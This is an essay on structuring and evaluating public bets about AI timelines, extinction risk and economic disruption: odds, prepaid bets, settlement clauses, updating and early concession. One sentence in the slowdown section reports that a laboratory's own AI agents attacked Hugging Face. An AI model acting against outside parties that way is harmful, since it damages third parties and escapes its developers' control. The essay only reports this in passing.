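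The odds also reveal more about one bettor's beliefs than the other's. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, which makes sense only if he thinks he has more than a 91% chance of winning. For Marcus, anything above 9% is enough, and the announcement warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. A loss would therefore count heavily against Brundage's stated view, but Marcus could have taken the bet thinking his chance was anywhere from 10% to 95%. Both men have also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. This makes the stakes smaller than they look, though the ratio is still 10:1.

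The growth bet's odds imply a 20% probability of fast growth. Suppose the person betting on fast growth thinks the chance is 30%, and their opponent thinks it is 2%. If fast growth doesn't happen, the first person loses a bet they expected to lose, and the outcome was only 1.4 times as probable on their opponent's view (98% against 70%). If it does happen, the outcome was 15 times as probable on the first person's view (30% against 2%). At long odds, then, losing is weak evidence against the side that backed the unlikely event but strong evidence against the side that gave the odds. Readers can make this calculation only if both parties publish their own probabilities. Barnett did so for the 2030 bet, but the growth bet's terms don't include the parties' probabilities.

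### Payment when one side expects catastrophe

The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky is prepaid, so the person who expects the world to end gets the money while it is still useful. Its wording rules out some unusual disputes. According to Caplan, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If everything looks normal, neither side may argue that an AI is deceiving everyone or that the world is a simulation. Caplan also wins if a particular person deliberately uses a controlled AI to end the world.

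Vasco Grilo, a donor who had become sceptical about extinction risk, made a much larger bet of this kind with Greg Colbourn in 2024. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports (*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, 2024). If Colbourn or any heir is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses. Colbourn also took $250 from Caplan and promised to pay $500 by January 2030 (Caplan, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, 2026).

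To see when such a bet is worthwhile for the side that pays first, compare it with an investment. Let *R* be the repayment as a multiple of the money advanced, after inflation, and let *p* be the chance that the repayment never comes. Each euro advanced then brings back (1 − *p*) × *R* on average. The same euro, invested at a real return of *r* a year for *T* years, grows to (1 + *r*)^*T*. The bet is better if

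(1 − *p*) × *R* > (1 + *r*)^*T*.

Grilo assumed a real return of 5%, the long-run average for world shares, over 3.67 years, so the investment would grow by a factor of 1.05^3.67, or 1.20. He expected to receive 90% of what Colbourn owes. Since *R* is 2, the bet beats the investment as long as he expects to receive at least 60%, which allows *p* to be as high as 40%.

| Prepaid bet | Paid first | Repayment, before inflation | Years | Real return a year, if repaid |
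|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | under 4 | over 19% |

For a lender who would otherwise have invested the money, *p* should include only the chance that people survive and the borrower fails to pay. It should exclude the chance of catastrophe, because if AI kills everyone, the lender's shares would be worth as little as the debt. Catastrophe belongs in *p* only if the lender would otherwise have spent or donated the money at once. Including it made no practical difference for Grilo, who put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. In general, though, someone can accept the optimist's side of a prepaid bet while privately thinking doom quite likely, so Caplan's description of his first bet as mainly a bet on interest rates is accurate.

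The same reasoning applies to the borrower and leads to the most common objection, that anyone who expects the world to end before a debt falls due can borrow from a bank. Zach Stein-Perlman argued under Grilo's post that Colbourn could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 four years later, rather than the €20,000 plus inflation he would owe under the bet. Colbourn answered that he could not get a bank loan without a stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate was not guaranteed to stay below 15% and he would put the pledged assets at some risk. Even at 15%, he would owe about 1.67 times the loan after 3.67 years, so the bet was more expensive than the loan. He defended the bet mainly as a public signal that he was serious. He also thought that €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than €20,000 in 2028, and he expected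 his own investments to more than double if the world survived.

Another commenter thought making losing bets for publicity was slightly harmful, because others then cannot infer bettors' beliefs from their bets. It does seem hard to infer Colbourn's beliefs from the odds, because his terms would suit a person who needs cash and cannot borrow elsewhere almost as well as a person who expects extinction. His written statements are much better evidence. Grilo reported that Colbourn put the median date of extinction slightly after the repayment date, so by Colbourn's own account he had roughly an even chance of having to pay.

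The second difficulty is the risk of default. Someone nearly sure that the world will end has little reason to save for the repayment. One commenter argued that it would even be rational for them to spend everything on prevention and deal with the reputational damage later. Colbourn rejected this, saying that he was perhaps 60% sure of doom and that burning the commons for short-term gain was the attitude that had caused the problem. Grilo thought Colbourn would pay, partly because Colbourn had entered the bet for altruistic reasons.

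Collateral would remove the need for trust, but it also removes most of the benefit. To receive €10,000 for a cause now, the borrower has to lock up at least €20,000 that could have gone to it. A critic pointed out that such a borrower would do better to skip the bet and donate €10,000 directly. This objection is weaker if the collateral is something like a house, which the owner can still live in. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a rental house if he lost, but he had heard that a contract secured on a house would probably be unenforceable. Both sides would also have to trust an escrow agent to hold the money, and automated cryptocurrency contracts need a large surplus of collateral in case prices fall. In practice these bets rely on reputation, as does the growth bet, which has no escrow even though Ho could owe $200,000.

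A prepaid bet on extinction is also limited because nobody will be left to see the pessimist win, and no drafting can change that. If humanity survives, Colbourn loses money and has a loss added to his record. People who want to learn something from either result would do better to bet on an earlier sign of danger, as Helm-Burger did in 2022. When someone suggested that Barnett and Besiroglu should pay him in advance, he replied that the sum was too small to change how he spent the intervening years.

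### Ways out before the deadline

The parties may lose interest in a long bet before it ends, so many people want a way to settle early. The 2022 offer allowed a series of two-year contracts under Tamay Besiroglu's early-settlement procedure, which bases the payout on the average of the odds the two sides report. To keep both sides honest, each must accept further bets at the odds it reported, and Besiroglu wrote that these bets must be fairly large.

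Under his rule, the further bet has to be at least half the size of the original to make exaggeration unprofitable. Suppose the pot is $200 and a bettor exaggerates their chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The average of the two reports rises by 10 points, so the payout rises by 10% of $200, or $20. The opponent can then force the bettor into a new bet at odds that are wrong by 20 points, which costs the bettor 20% of the new pot on average. That loss exceeds the $20 gain once the new pot exceeds $100. A person who wants to leave may therefore end up with another substantial bet on the same question.

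One commenter, Dagon, saw no reason to expect opponents who consider each other irrational to move closer together on a question that nobody can test in the meantime. He recommended betting instead on shorter-term events about which the two views differ. That is good advice when such events exist, but Besiroglu had designed his procedure for people who had looked for them and found none.

MichaelStJules suggested relying on outside odds from a prediction market or Metaculus, so that the bettors don't set the odds themselves. But if Marcus and Brundage had agreed to settle at the Metaculus forecast, Brundage could have owed most of his stake within weeks, without any news about AI. At a 17% chance of winning, his share of the $22,000 pot was $3,740, so he would have had to give up $16,260. This is because forecasters never shared the confidence he expressed in his odds. A settlement clause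 should therefore pay according to how far the outside forecast has moved since the bet was signed. The forecast also needs enough participants that neither side can manipulate it.

Bettors tend to put off choosing a judge for disputes. The growth bet leaves its arbiter for later, and the announcement by Marcus and Brundage names no panel. The choice is easiest at the start, when neither side knows which judge would favour it. Caplan and Karnofsky handled one part of this well by listing three substitutes, in order, in case Caplan dies or becomes incapacitated. Under the 2022 offer, if the sides disagreed about the robot, Barnett and Besiroglu would email the paper or video's first author and ask whether the system met the terms. This favours their opponents, since an inventor has an obvious interest in saying yes. The pair also favoured their opponents when they adjusted the cost of an old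 training run for falling computer prices, promising to use whichever of two methods suited the other side.

The hardest exit clause to write is the one for a deliberate slowdown. The person who asked for such a clause in 2022 did not expect a slowdown but did not want "to be invested in it not happening". The worry makes sense because many people with short timelines would like the laboratories to slow down, and an ordinary bet gives them a financial reason to hope they don't.

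Events in 2026 show how much that one-sentence clause left undefined. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The same month Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of a new model after internal safety tests, according to Reuters. Two major laboratories had deliberately slowed down, but there was no sign that they had coordinated, and a few weeks can hardly decide a bet that runs for years. It is also unclear whether holding back a finished model slows development or only its use. Because the proposed wording was "deliberate or coordinated", a bettor about to lose could still have argued that the bet was void.

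Leaving the clause out causes a different problem, because the two sides can then dispute what a loss shows. Neither the Marcus–Brundage terms nor the growth bet mentions a slowdown. If Brundage falls one task short at the end of 2027 while a laboratory is holding back a model that might have done it, the judges are supposed to ask what is technically feasible but cannot test that model. If they count the task as failed, Brundage can say that he was right about the technology and wrong about company policy, and Marcus can answer that the bet was about what AI would be able to do by a certain date, whatever the reason. Longer pauses would make this a real problem. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development.

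One argument against voiding the bet is that laboratories may slow down because their systems have become dangerous, and the clause would then cancel the bet just when the short-timelines side has been proved partly right. OpenAI's August pause, for example, followed an attack by its own AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A better clause would extend the deadline by the length of any slowdown that passes a stated minimum, say three months at two or more named laboratories. The other reasonable choice is to have no clause and to say so, in which case each side's probability should already include the chance of a slowdown.

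### A checklist for drafting

- Work through the proxy's questions or past data, and extend the trend to the deadline, before agreeing to anything.
- List the ways each side could win while being wrong about the real disagreement. Change the terms if any of them is likely.
- Get both sides' probabilities for the exact event, set the odds between them, and publish all three numbers.
- If the bet has several conditions, have the judge report how many were met.
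- If one side expects catastrophe, bet on an earlier event. Failing that, prepay only what the lender can afford to lose to default.
- Name a judge and a substitute on the day of signing, and agree how to correct mistakes in the terms.
- Base any early settlement on the change in an outside forecast since that day.
- Say what happens in a slowdown, including which laboratories count and how long it has to last.

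## Estimating the chance of losing while the bet runs

A bettor's chance of losing keeps changing after the bet begins, even in months without news. Either side can calculate it with a few lines of arithmetic. Choosing the assumptions is harder, and a bettor who chooses them after the bet has gone badly can get almost any answer.

### When time passes and nothing happens

Let F(*t*) be the probability a forecaster gives, on the day the bet starts, that the event will happen by time *t*, and let *T* be the deadline. If nothing has happened by *t*, the chance that the event will still come before the deadline is

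(F(*T*) − F(*t*)) / (1 − F(*t*)).

The numerator is the probability that the forecaster originally assigned to the event happening in the time still left. The denominator is the total probability they assigned to all futures in which the event has not happened yet, including those in which it never does.

Suppose the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening within 36 months and assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that if the event hasn't happened yet, its chance of happening in the next month is always the same. That rate is about 1.9% a month, so the chance of the event happening within the first 24 months, F(24), is 37%. If it hasn't happened by then, the chance that it happens in the remaining 12 months is (50 − 37) / (100 − 37), or about 21%.

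Another forecaster also says 50%, but puts half of that in the last year. F(24) is then 25%, and after the same 24 months the chance is 25/75, or 33%. The table also includes a forecaster who expects the event early. The early and late forecasters both spread their probability evenly within each year.

| How the 50% falls across the three years | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 30 months |
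|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 25, 15 and 10 points | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| Constant hazard rate: about 21, 16 and 13 points | 37% | 21% | 11% |
| Late: 12.5, 12.5 and 25 points | 43% | 33% | 20% |

All three people made the same bet at the same headline probability, yet after two years one of them should be twice as confident as another. If none of them wrote down how that probability was spread over time, all three can now say they always expected the event to come late, and nobody can check. Stating F at two or three dates before the deadline is enough to prevent this. It also means that a forecaster who expects the event late gets less credit if it comes early.

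Two years without the predicted event are only weak evidence about which shape of forecast was right. The late forecaster gave this outcome a 75% chance and the constant-hazard forecaster gave it 63%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. An onlooker who started out unsure which forecaster to believe should still be nearly as unsure.

Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defined AGI in his June post *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If each date means the end of the year, and 2027 ends without AGI, his chance for 2034 should fall to 25/75, or 33%. His new median should be the date by which he originally gave AGI a 62.5% chance. Interpolating linearly between his last two figures puts that in the middle of 2040. So about eighteen months without AGI after the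 post should push his median back by five and a half years, even if he learns nothing else about AI.

Bettors usually also learn things that the formula leaves out. A bettor can account for a piece of news by converting the probability to odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio. A chance of 21% is odds of 0.26 to 1. If a laboratory reports a result that is twice as probable when the event is coming in time as when it isn't, the odds rise to 0.52 to 1, which is a chance of 34%. A losing bettor will be tempted to read every month's news as doubling the odds, so it helps to name in advance some results that would lower them.

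### Conditions that share a cause

In a bet on one event, the long-timelines side becomes more likely to win each month the event doesn't happen. In the constant-hazard example, their chance of winning rises from 50% to 79% in two years. Their position worsens when a milestone is reached, and if the bet lists several, they have to work out what the first one implies about the rest.

In a hypothetical bet, a person loses if at least two of seven milestones happen, and each has a 30% chance of happening. If the milestones are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7^7, or 8%, and the chance that exactly one happens is 7 × 0.3 × 0.7^6, or 25%. That leaves a 67% chance of losing.

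AI milestones are rarely independent, because the same improvements in models and computing power bring many of them closer. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast, giving each milestone a 55% chance, or slow, giving each a 5% chance. Each milestone still has a 30% chance overall. The chance of at least two is 96% if progress is fast and 4% if it is slow, so the chance of losing is now 50%. This is lower than before because the successes cluster. If progress is fast, nearly four milestones are reached on average, though two are enough to lose the bet.

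Suppose one milestone happens soon after the start. It was eleven times as likely in the fast world, so the chance that the world is fast rises from 50% to 11/12, or about 92%. The person then loses if any of the other six milestones happens, which has a 99% chance in the fast world and a 26% chance in the slow one. Weighting these by the updated chance of each world gives about a 93% chance of losing.

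| Chance of losing | Independent milestones | Fast or slow world |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 67% | 50% |
| One milestone happens almost at once | 88% | 93% |
| Half the time has gone and none has happened | 36% | 10% |

The last row assumes that half of each milestone's chance of being met fell in the first half of the bet. A shared cause makes both news and the absence of news more informative, so a bettor who treats the conditions as independent will update too little on either.

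How much one milestone should change the estimate depends on why it was reached. If AI had a 30% chance of passing the test even in the slow world, the likelihood ratio is 55/30 instead of 11, and the chance of losing rises only to about 74%. Barnett and his opponent disagreed about this after Minerva's score on MATH, though neither quantified it.

If a single cause drives progress on all the milestones, they are met in order of difficulty, and the chance of meeting at least two is the chance of meeting the second-easiest. With all seven at 30%, that is 30%. A forecaster can quickly check any bet that counts conditions by estimating the chance of the condition that would decide it. Marcus (2022) drafted a $100,000 bet against Elon Musk in which an AI would have to pass at least three of five tests to count as AGI, so the third-easiest test would decide it. Brundage's bet depends on the eighth-easiest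 task, which is almost certainly one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel items. A forecaster who sees AI complete the first five tasks therefore learns less about Brundage's chances than they might assume from the count.

Conditions can also be mutually exclusive, or nearly so. Karnofsky wins his bet with Caplan if world output quadruples or halves before 2045. It is very unlikely to do both, so his chance of winning is roughly the sum of the two probabilities. If he gave 12% to quadrupling and 5% to halving, he would have about the 17% he needs to break even.

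Sometimes the conditions settle a bet long before its deadline. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 and $25,000 on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. (This Marcus is not Gary Marcus.) Remmelt wins if at least two of three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6bn;
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400m;
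- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5bn in any quarter until the end of 2026.

During 2026 a commenter on the post by Remmelt and Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had taken in $13.1bn in 2025. Both AI companies had cleared their thresholds for that year, and presumably for 2026 too. Remmelt needed more than one condition to win, and only the Nvidia one could still be met. With months left, Remmelt had no chance of winning, and a collapse in AI share prices that autumn could not have changed that.

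### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

A bet can instead require every condition to hold, so each one gives the bettor another way to lose. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (2026), Freddie deBoer bet $5,000 that the American economy would stay normal, and he wins only if all seventeen of his conditions hold. They cover unemployment, output, jobs, inflation, share prices, productivity, profit margins, wages in computing, the pay advantage of a degree, and several measures of inequality. He wrote that he was tired of predictions without present evidence and wanted to put his own view on record before he stopped writing about AI.

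In a reply quoted in precariatmusings's *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, Alexander said that his median for AGI was the early 2030s and that it might take a few more years to affect the economy this much. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview on 18 February, reports that deBoer regarded the reply as a familiar retreat, in which people make an extravagant claim and swap it for a safer one when pressed. The two had not agreed on terms at that point.

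DeBoer's complaint fits executives who predict mass job losses within a few years better than it fits Alexander. The figures Alexander published that June put the chance of AGI by February 2029 at about 29%, before allowing any time for the economy to respond. Nobody with that forecast should take the AI side of an even bet for 2029. His own counter-offer looks harder to justify. If the economic effects take three years to appear, AGI has to arrive by February 2033, and his June figures put the chance of that at about 43%. He would have to rely partly on the conditions that can fail without AI.

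In a comment on Kling's essay, deBoer wrote that he had found it hard to set thresholds for the bet that would hold up in a catastrophe unrelated to AI. He chose 18% unemployment partly because the rate had reached about 15% a few years earlier for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Kling expected many or all of the thresholds to be broken within six or eight years, which is close to Alexander's position.

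The Manifold market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* covers the original three-year terms. Its estimate of deBoer's chance of winning was 60% on 18 February 2026, with 153 traders, and 61% on 23 February, with 182.

That price makes sense only if the conditions are correlated. If each of the seventeen independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 0.9^17, or about 17%. A second market, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, prices each condition separately. On 19 April 2026 the prices ranged from 71%, for no occupational category losing half its jobs, to 92%, for the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) staying below 0.60. The product of the seventeen prices is about 8%.

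The whole list can't be more likely to hold than its least likely condition, the one on jobs, which traders put at 71%. They put the whole list at 61%, which is close to that limit. The two estimates imply that if the jobs condition holds, there is about an 86% chance that the other sixteen all hold too. This comparison is rough because different people traded in the two markets, two months apart. But the high figure is reasonable, because most of the conditions would fail in the same crisis, whether AI or something else caused it, and none would fail in an ordinary three years.

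### Chances that come from the wording

The jobs condition is the weakest partly because its wording is ambiguous. Traders asked whether "occupational category" refers to the major groups in the official statistics or to detailed occupations such as interpreters and translators. One trader saw a "huge odds difference" between the two readings. zeshen would take deBoer's side on every condition except this one.

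A bettor can quantify the risk from such a dispute. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a judge would choose the narrow reading, a 40% chance that some detailed occupation loses half its jobs, and a 2% chance that a major group does. DeBoer's chance of losing on this condition is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2%, or 21%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the narrow reading and has little to do with whether AI transforms the economy.

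The same separation is useful in any bet. Call the claim in dispute *C*. A bettor who believes *C* has a chance of winning equal to

P(*C*) × P(win if *C* is true) + P(*C* is false) × P(win if *C* is false).

The second product is the chance of winning on a technicality. Suppose that late in a bet, a long-timelines bettor thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will still lack the ability at the deadline, in which case they certainly win. They also think that if AI does have the ability, there is a 10% chance that nobody publishes a result that meets the terms. Their chance of winning is 5% + 0.95 × 10%, or 14.5%, and about two-thirds of that comes from the technicality. A bettor who reports only "about 15%" hides this from the opponent, and possibly from themselves. Faster progress reduces the chance that AI will lack the ability, but it can increase the chance of winning on a technicality if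 laboratories stop reporting scores on tests that have become too easy.

The first product can be smaller than people expect, because it is possible to be right and still lose. During the Covid pandemic the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a 70% chance that the Omicron variant would sweep through the United States by March 2022 and more or less end the pandemic. Karnofsky proposed a bet, and they settled on terms under which Mowshowitz needed 75% of the cases after 1 January 2022 to come before the end of February. *Fun exercise*, a forum post about the bet, points out that the largest wave so far could have come, dropped quickly and been the last, with only half the cases inside the window. The post's guess is that Mowshowitz carried his 70% over from the claim to the bet without estimating the new terms properly. If he was 70% sure of the claim, had a 70% chance of meeting the terms if it was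 true, and a 10% chance otherwise, his real chance was 52%. (The last two figures are invented.)

### How far an estimate should move

A person who updates correctly cannot expect their average belief next month to differ from their belief today. In a 2007 essay Yudkowsky called this conservation of expected evidence. For a hypothesis *H* and a possible observation *E*,

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* if *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* if not *E*).

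The left side is the present belief, and the right side is the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. So a bettor who expects to be less confident next month, averaged over everything that might happen, already has reason to be less confident now.

A bettor can predict that they will probably be less confident later without expecting their probability to fall on average. In the 36-month example, the first month has a 98.1% chance of passing without the event, which lowers the bettor's probability from 50% to 49%, and a 1.9% chance of including the event, which raises it to 100%. The average is still 50%. So a short-timelines bettor can say in January that they will almost certainly be a little less confident in February without making a mistake. But a bettor who says that their timelines always get longer after the excitement of a new model wears off, and who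 hasn't lengthened them yet, is probably making a mistake.

A participant in the LessWrong dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* writes that his timelines depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after talking to some friends and less than ten years away after talking to others. Changing his estimate is reasonable if a conversation gives him arguments he could not have predicted. But if he knows on Monday whom he will see on Tuesday and which way his estimate will shift, he should either change it on Monday or leave it unchanged on Tuesday.

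Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this idea into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability, *p*, and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when the answer is known. If someone updates correctly, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. A question that starts at 50% and runs until it resolves should therefore produce 0.25 of movement on average, however many times the person updates.

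Movement on a single bet can be far from the average. In the constant-hazard example, a bettor records only about 0.007 of movement if all 36 months pass without the event, because each update is tiny. If the event arrives just after the twenty-fourth month, the jump from 21% to 100% alone adds 0.63. The test therefore needs many questions to show that someone updates badly, though it can raise suspicion with fewer. Suppose the LessWrong participant's chance of superintelligence within ten years swings between 10% and 50%. Each swing adds 0.16, so two add 0.32, which is more than a perfect updater should expect over the full course of any yes-or-no question. A year of such conversations would add many times that, with the question no closer to an answer.

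Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to individual people's forecasts of geopolitical events, an algorithm's running estimates of who would win baseball games, and prices on a sports-betting exchange. The people moved their probabilities by more than the drop in their uncertainty could justify. The algorithm's estimates moved by close to the justified amount, and the exchange's prices moved by only slightly more than that.

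In a second study, *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues examined how updating habits relate to accuracy, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. They measured separately how often people updated, how far each update moved the forecast, and how often people re-entered their old number. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the less skilled tended to confirm their first judgment or make rare, large revisions.

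Making small, frequent updates does not guarantee accuracy. People who updated in small steps did better because their first forecasts were better, so someone who starts with a bad forecast and updates this way will stay wrong for a long time. Frequent updaters also looked up more information, which probably partly explains why they were more accurate. The questions were about politics and typically ran for months, whereas a timelines bet runs for years and can be decided by one announcement. Caplan was right to change his estimate substantially after GPT-4 took his exam.

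Even so, the findings suggest that in the 36-month example, a quiet month should lower the short-timelines bettor's estimated chance of winning by one to two percentage points. If they change their estimate by ten points in a month, they should be able to name the event that justifies it. If the estimate hasn't changed in a year, they have probably stopped checking the evidence.

### What outside prices add, and where they mislead

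Other people's forecasts are useful because those people have no stake in the bettor having been right. They are also the easiest way to notice that an estimate is out of date, provided the forecasts are recent. Metaculus's odds from January 2025 on the bet between Marcus and Brundage, for instance, are of little use to either man now.

Thin markets on distant events price near-certainties too low. In April 2026, the condition that unemployment stays at or below 18% cost 89. Somebody who was sure of it could buy and collect 100 in February 2029, but that is a return of about 4% a year, and most traders can find a better use for their play money before then. So nobody pushes the price up to where they think it belongs. One trader thought that each condition except the jobs one had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The error becomes serious when a bettor multiplies prices together.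 Seventeen independent conditions would all hold 84% of the time if each had a 99% chance of holding, but only 17% of the time if each had a 90% chance.

A few traders can also keep the price in a small market from moving. One trader in the market on deBoer's whole bet placed a standing order to bet 2,000 units of play money against him at 66%, and offered to bet more. Until someone filled that order, the price could not rise above 66%, even if other traders thought the chance was higher. Another trader refused to take part, arguing that the terms were so wide and the jobs condition so narrow that neither outcome would mean much. The price leaves out the views of people who stay away because they think the question is badly written.

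Comparing two markets can expose such problems. One question in *Markets by Scott Alexander*, a list of markets he has opened on Manifold, asks whether by 2028 there will be a visible break in the trend of American output, unemployment or productivity that most economists attribute to AI. In June 2026 the price was 42%, with 618 traders. The February price on deBoer's bet implied a 39% chance that he would lose. A visible break in a trend is far milder than 18% unemployment or a 30% fall in output, so it should be much more likely, even though deBoer's deadline is a year or so later. Either one of the prices is wrong, or much of the 39% comes from the jobs condition. A bettor who used the 39% as a forecast of economic upheaval would be badly misled.

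AI systems now offer another outside view. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He is less sure about conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A bettor with several linked milestones needs conditional estimates, so for now it is safer to ask an AI forecaster about each milestone separately and work out by hand how the milestones affect each other's chances.

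Alexander also writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and he counts that among their failures. Some of the experts he mentions don't think there is a real anomaly. If he is right, though, outside forecasts probably give AI milestones too low a probability, so a long-timelines bettor should assume their own chance of losing is higher than those forecasts imply. This correction doesn't automatically apply to bets like deBoer's, because an AI can solve a famous problem years before it changes the unemployment rate.

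## Deciding whether to concede before the deadline

### The price of paying early

A bettor who expects to lose can pay now, or wait and keep a small chance of winning. Call the bettor's own stake *L*, the possible gain *W* and the chance of winning *p*. On average, waiting is worth

*pW* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Conceding is worth −*L*, because it forfeits the whole stake. Waiting is worth *p* × (*L* + *W*) more, which is the chance of winning times the pot. Conceding early gives that amount of expected value to the other side.

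Barnett didn't say how likely he thought his side was to win when he conceded in March 2023. If it had a 10% chance in each bet, conceding gave up an expected $100 in the 2026 bet, where each side staked $500, and $200 in the 2030 bet, where his side staked $500 against $1,500. Someone who concedes ten bets, each with a 10% chance of winning, will on average give up one they would have won.

In a fair early settlement, the bettor pays their expected loss, *L* − *p*(*L* + *W*), which is $400 for the 2026 bet and $300 for the 2030 bet. If *p* equals the bet's implied probability, neither side owes anything, and if *p* is higher, the other side should pay the bettor.

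Paying now is even more expensive once you count the interest the money could earn before the deadline. The last two columns of the table assume 5% a year.

| Bet, with a 10% chance of winning | Gift | Fair settlement | Gift with interest | Fair settlement with interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 against $500, 2.8 years left | $100 | $400 | $151 | $349 |
| $500 against $1,500, 6.8 years left | $200 | $300 | $285 | $215 |

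The figures with interest are somewhat too high for a long-timelines bettor, who has to pay as soon as events meet the criteria, possibly well before the deadline. Even so, conceding a full stake early gives money away, so a bettor needs a non-financial reason to do it.

### What the gift can buy

A person with short timelines may have more use for money now than in several years. Helm-Burger, for example, planned to spend his winnings on equipment for AI safety research. This is mainly an argument for a settlement. Suppose that in the even bet the loser puts their own chance of winning at 10%, while the winner puts it at 2%. Ignoring interest, the loser would pay at most $400 to get out and the winner would accept no less than $480, so they can't agree. But if the winner thinks a dollar at the deadline is worth only 70 cents today, $336 now is as good as the expected $480 later, and any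 payment between $336 and $400 suits both sides. Allowing the loser 5% interest lowers the upper limit to $349, which is still above $336. The loser has no reason to pay $500 in either case.

By conceding early, a forecaster also lets other people know about a change of mind while they can still act on it. Barnett and Besiroglu had made their offer to stop a movement's leaders from acting hastily, so their readers had good reason to want to know that one of the two now expected to lose. Paying shows that the change of mind is sincere, but onlookers can't infer much about its size. If a bettor with a $1,000 pot thinks the benefits of conceding are worth $100, they will concede at any chance of winning below 10%. Onlookers don't know about the $100, so they can't work out the 10%. They learn more if the bettor publishes the probability, which also leaves the bet running.

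Credibility is a weaker reason to concede early. Forum members praised Barnett for conceding and for explaining what had gone wrong, but a bettor can publish such an explanation at any time. A bettor can also earn a reputation for honoring bets by paying once the bet is lost. If people came to expect early concessions, they would also start to accuse anyone who waited of bad faith.

Barnett also disliked the idea of winning on a technicality. That is honourable, but it didn't require him to pay early. He could have waited until the deadline, when he would have known whether his win really was a technicality, and then refused the winnings or paid his opponents anyway. His reason does lower the expected cost of conceding, though, because a bettor who would refuse such a win should leave its probability out of *p*. If such a bettor has a 5% chance of being right and another 9.5% chance of winning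 only through the wording, conceding a $1,000 pot has an expected cost of $50 rather than $145.

The remaining consideration is attention. Barnett did not want people to spend years claiming victory over him. Bryan Caplan, who refused to concede, provides the best evidence of how much a bet can weigh on someone.

### Caplan's bet on Brexit

In 2008 Caplan challenged the writer Mark Steyn, who had called a forecast that the European Union would collapse by 2020 "rather cautious". Caplan offered to bet $100 at even odds that no member country with more than 10 million people would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. Steyn accepted, and so did David Henderson, an economist who wrote for the same blog as Caplan.

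After Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, Steyn seemed to be declaring victory, and several friends advised Caplan to concede. Caplan (2016) wrote that he now thought Steyn would win, but that the terms of the bet had not yet been met. Readers told him to "be a man" and pay at once, and one thought he was trying to "chisel". Henderson, who would collect $100 if Caplan lost, replied that Caplan had not lost yet.

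Caplan nearly got into trouble by promising to pay as soon as the British Parliament voted for unilateral exit or the EU removed Britain as a member. Early in 2017, Parliament passed an act allowing the government to begin the withdrawal, and Steyn could have argued that this was the vote Caplan had meant. But Caplan had already gone back to the wording of the bet in November 2016, writing that he would pay when Britain officially left "and not a minute before" (Caplan, 2016).

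Britain left on 31 January 2020, 30 days after the deadline, so Caplan won. In *I Win My EU Bet* (Econlib, 2020), he admits that he was lucky, but explains that he had included the phrase "officially withdraws" to cover this kind of long delay. The readers who demanded payment in 2016 were treating a likely loss as an actual one.

Caplan won, but he wrote that in the last two years of the bet he had spent far too much time checking a website of election odds and wondering whether he could save his perfect record. Even if his chance of winning had been 50%, conceding would have cost him only $100 on average, so a person who cared only about the money should have conceded and stopped checking. But Caplan cared about his record, which conceding would certainly have ended. Saving attention is therefore a good reason to concede only if the bettor will stop thinking about the bet after paying.

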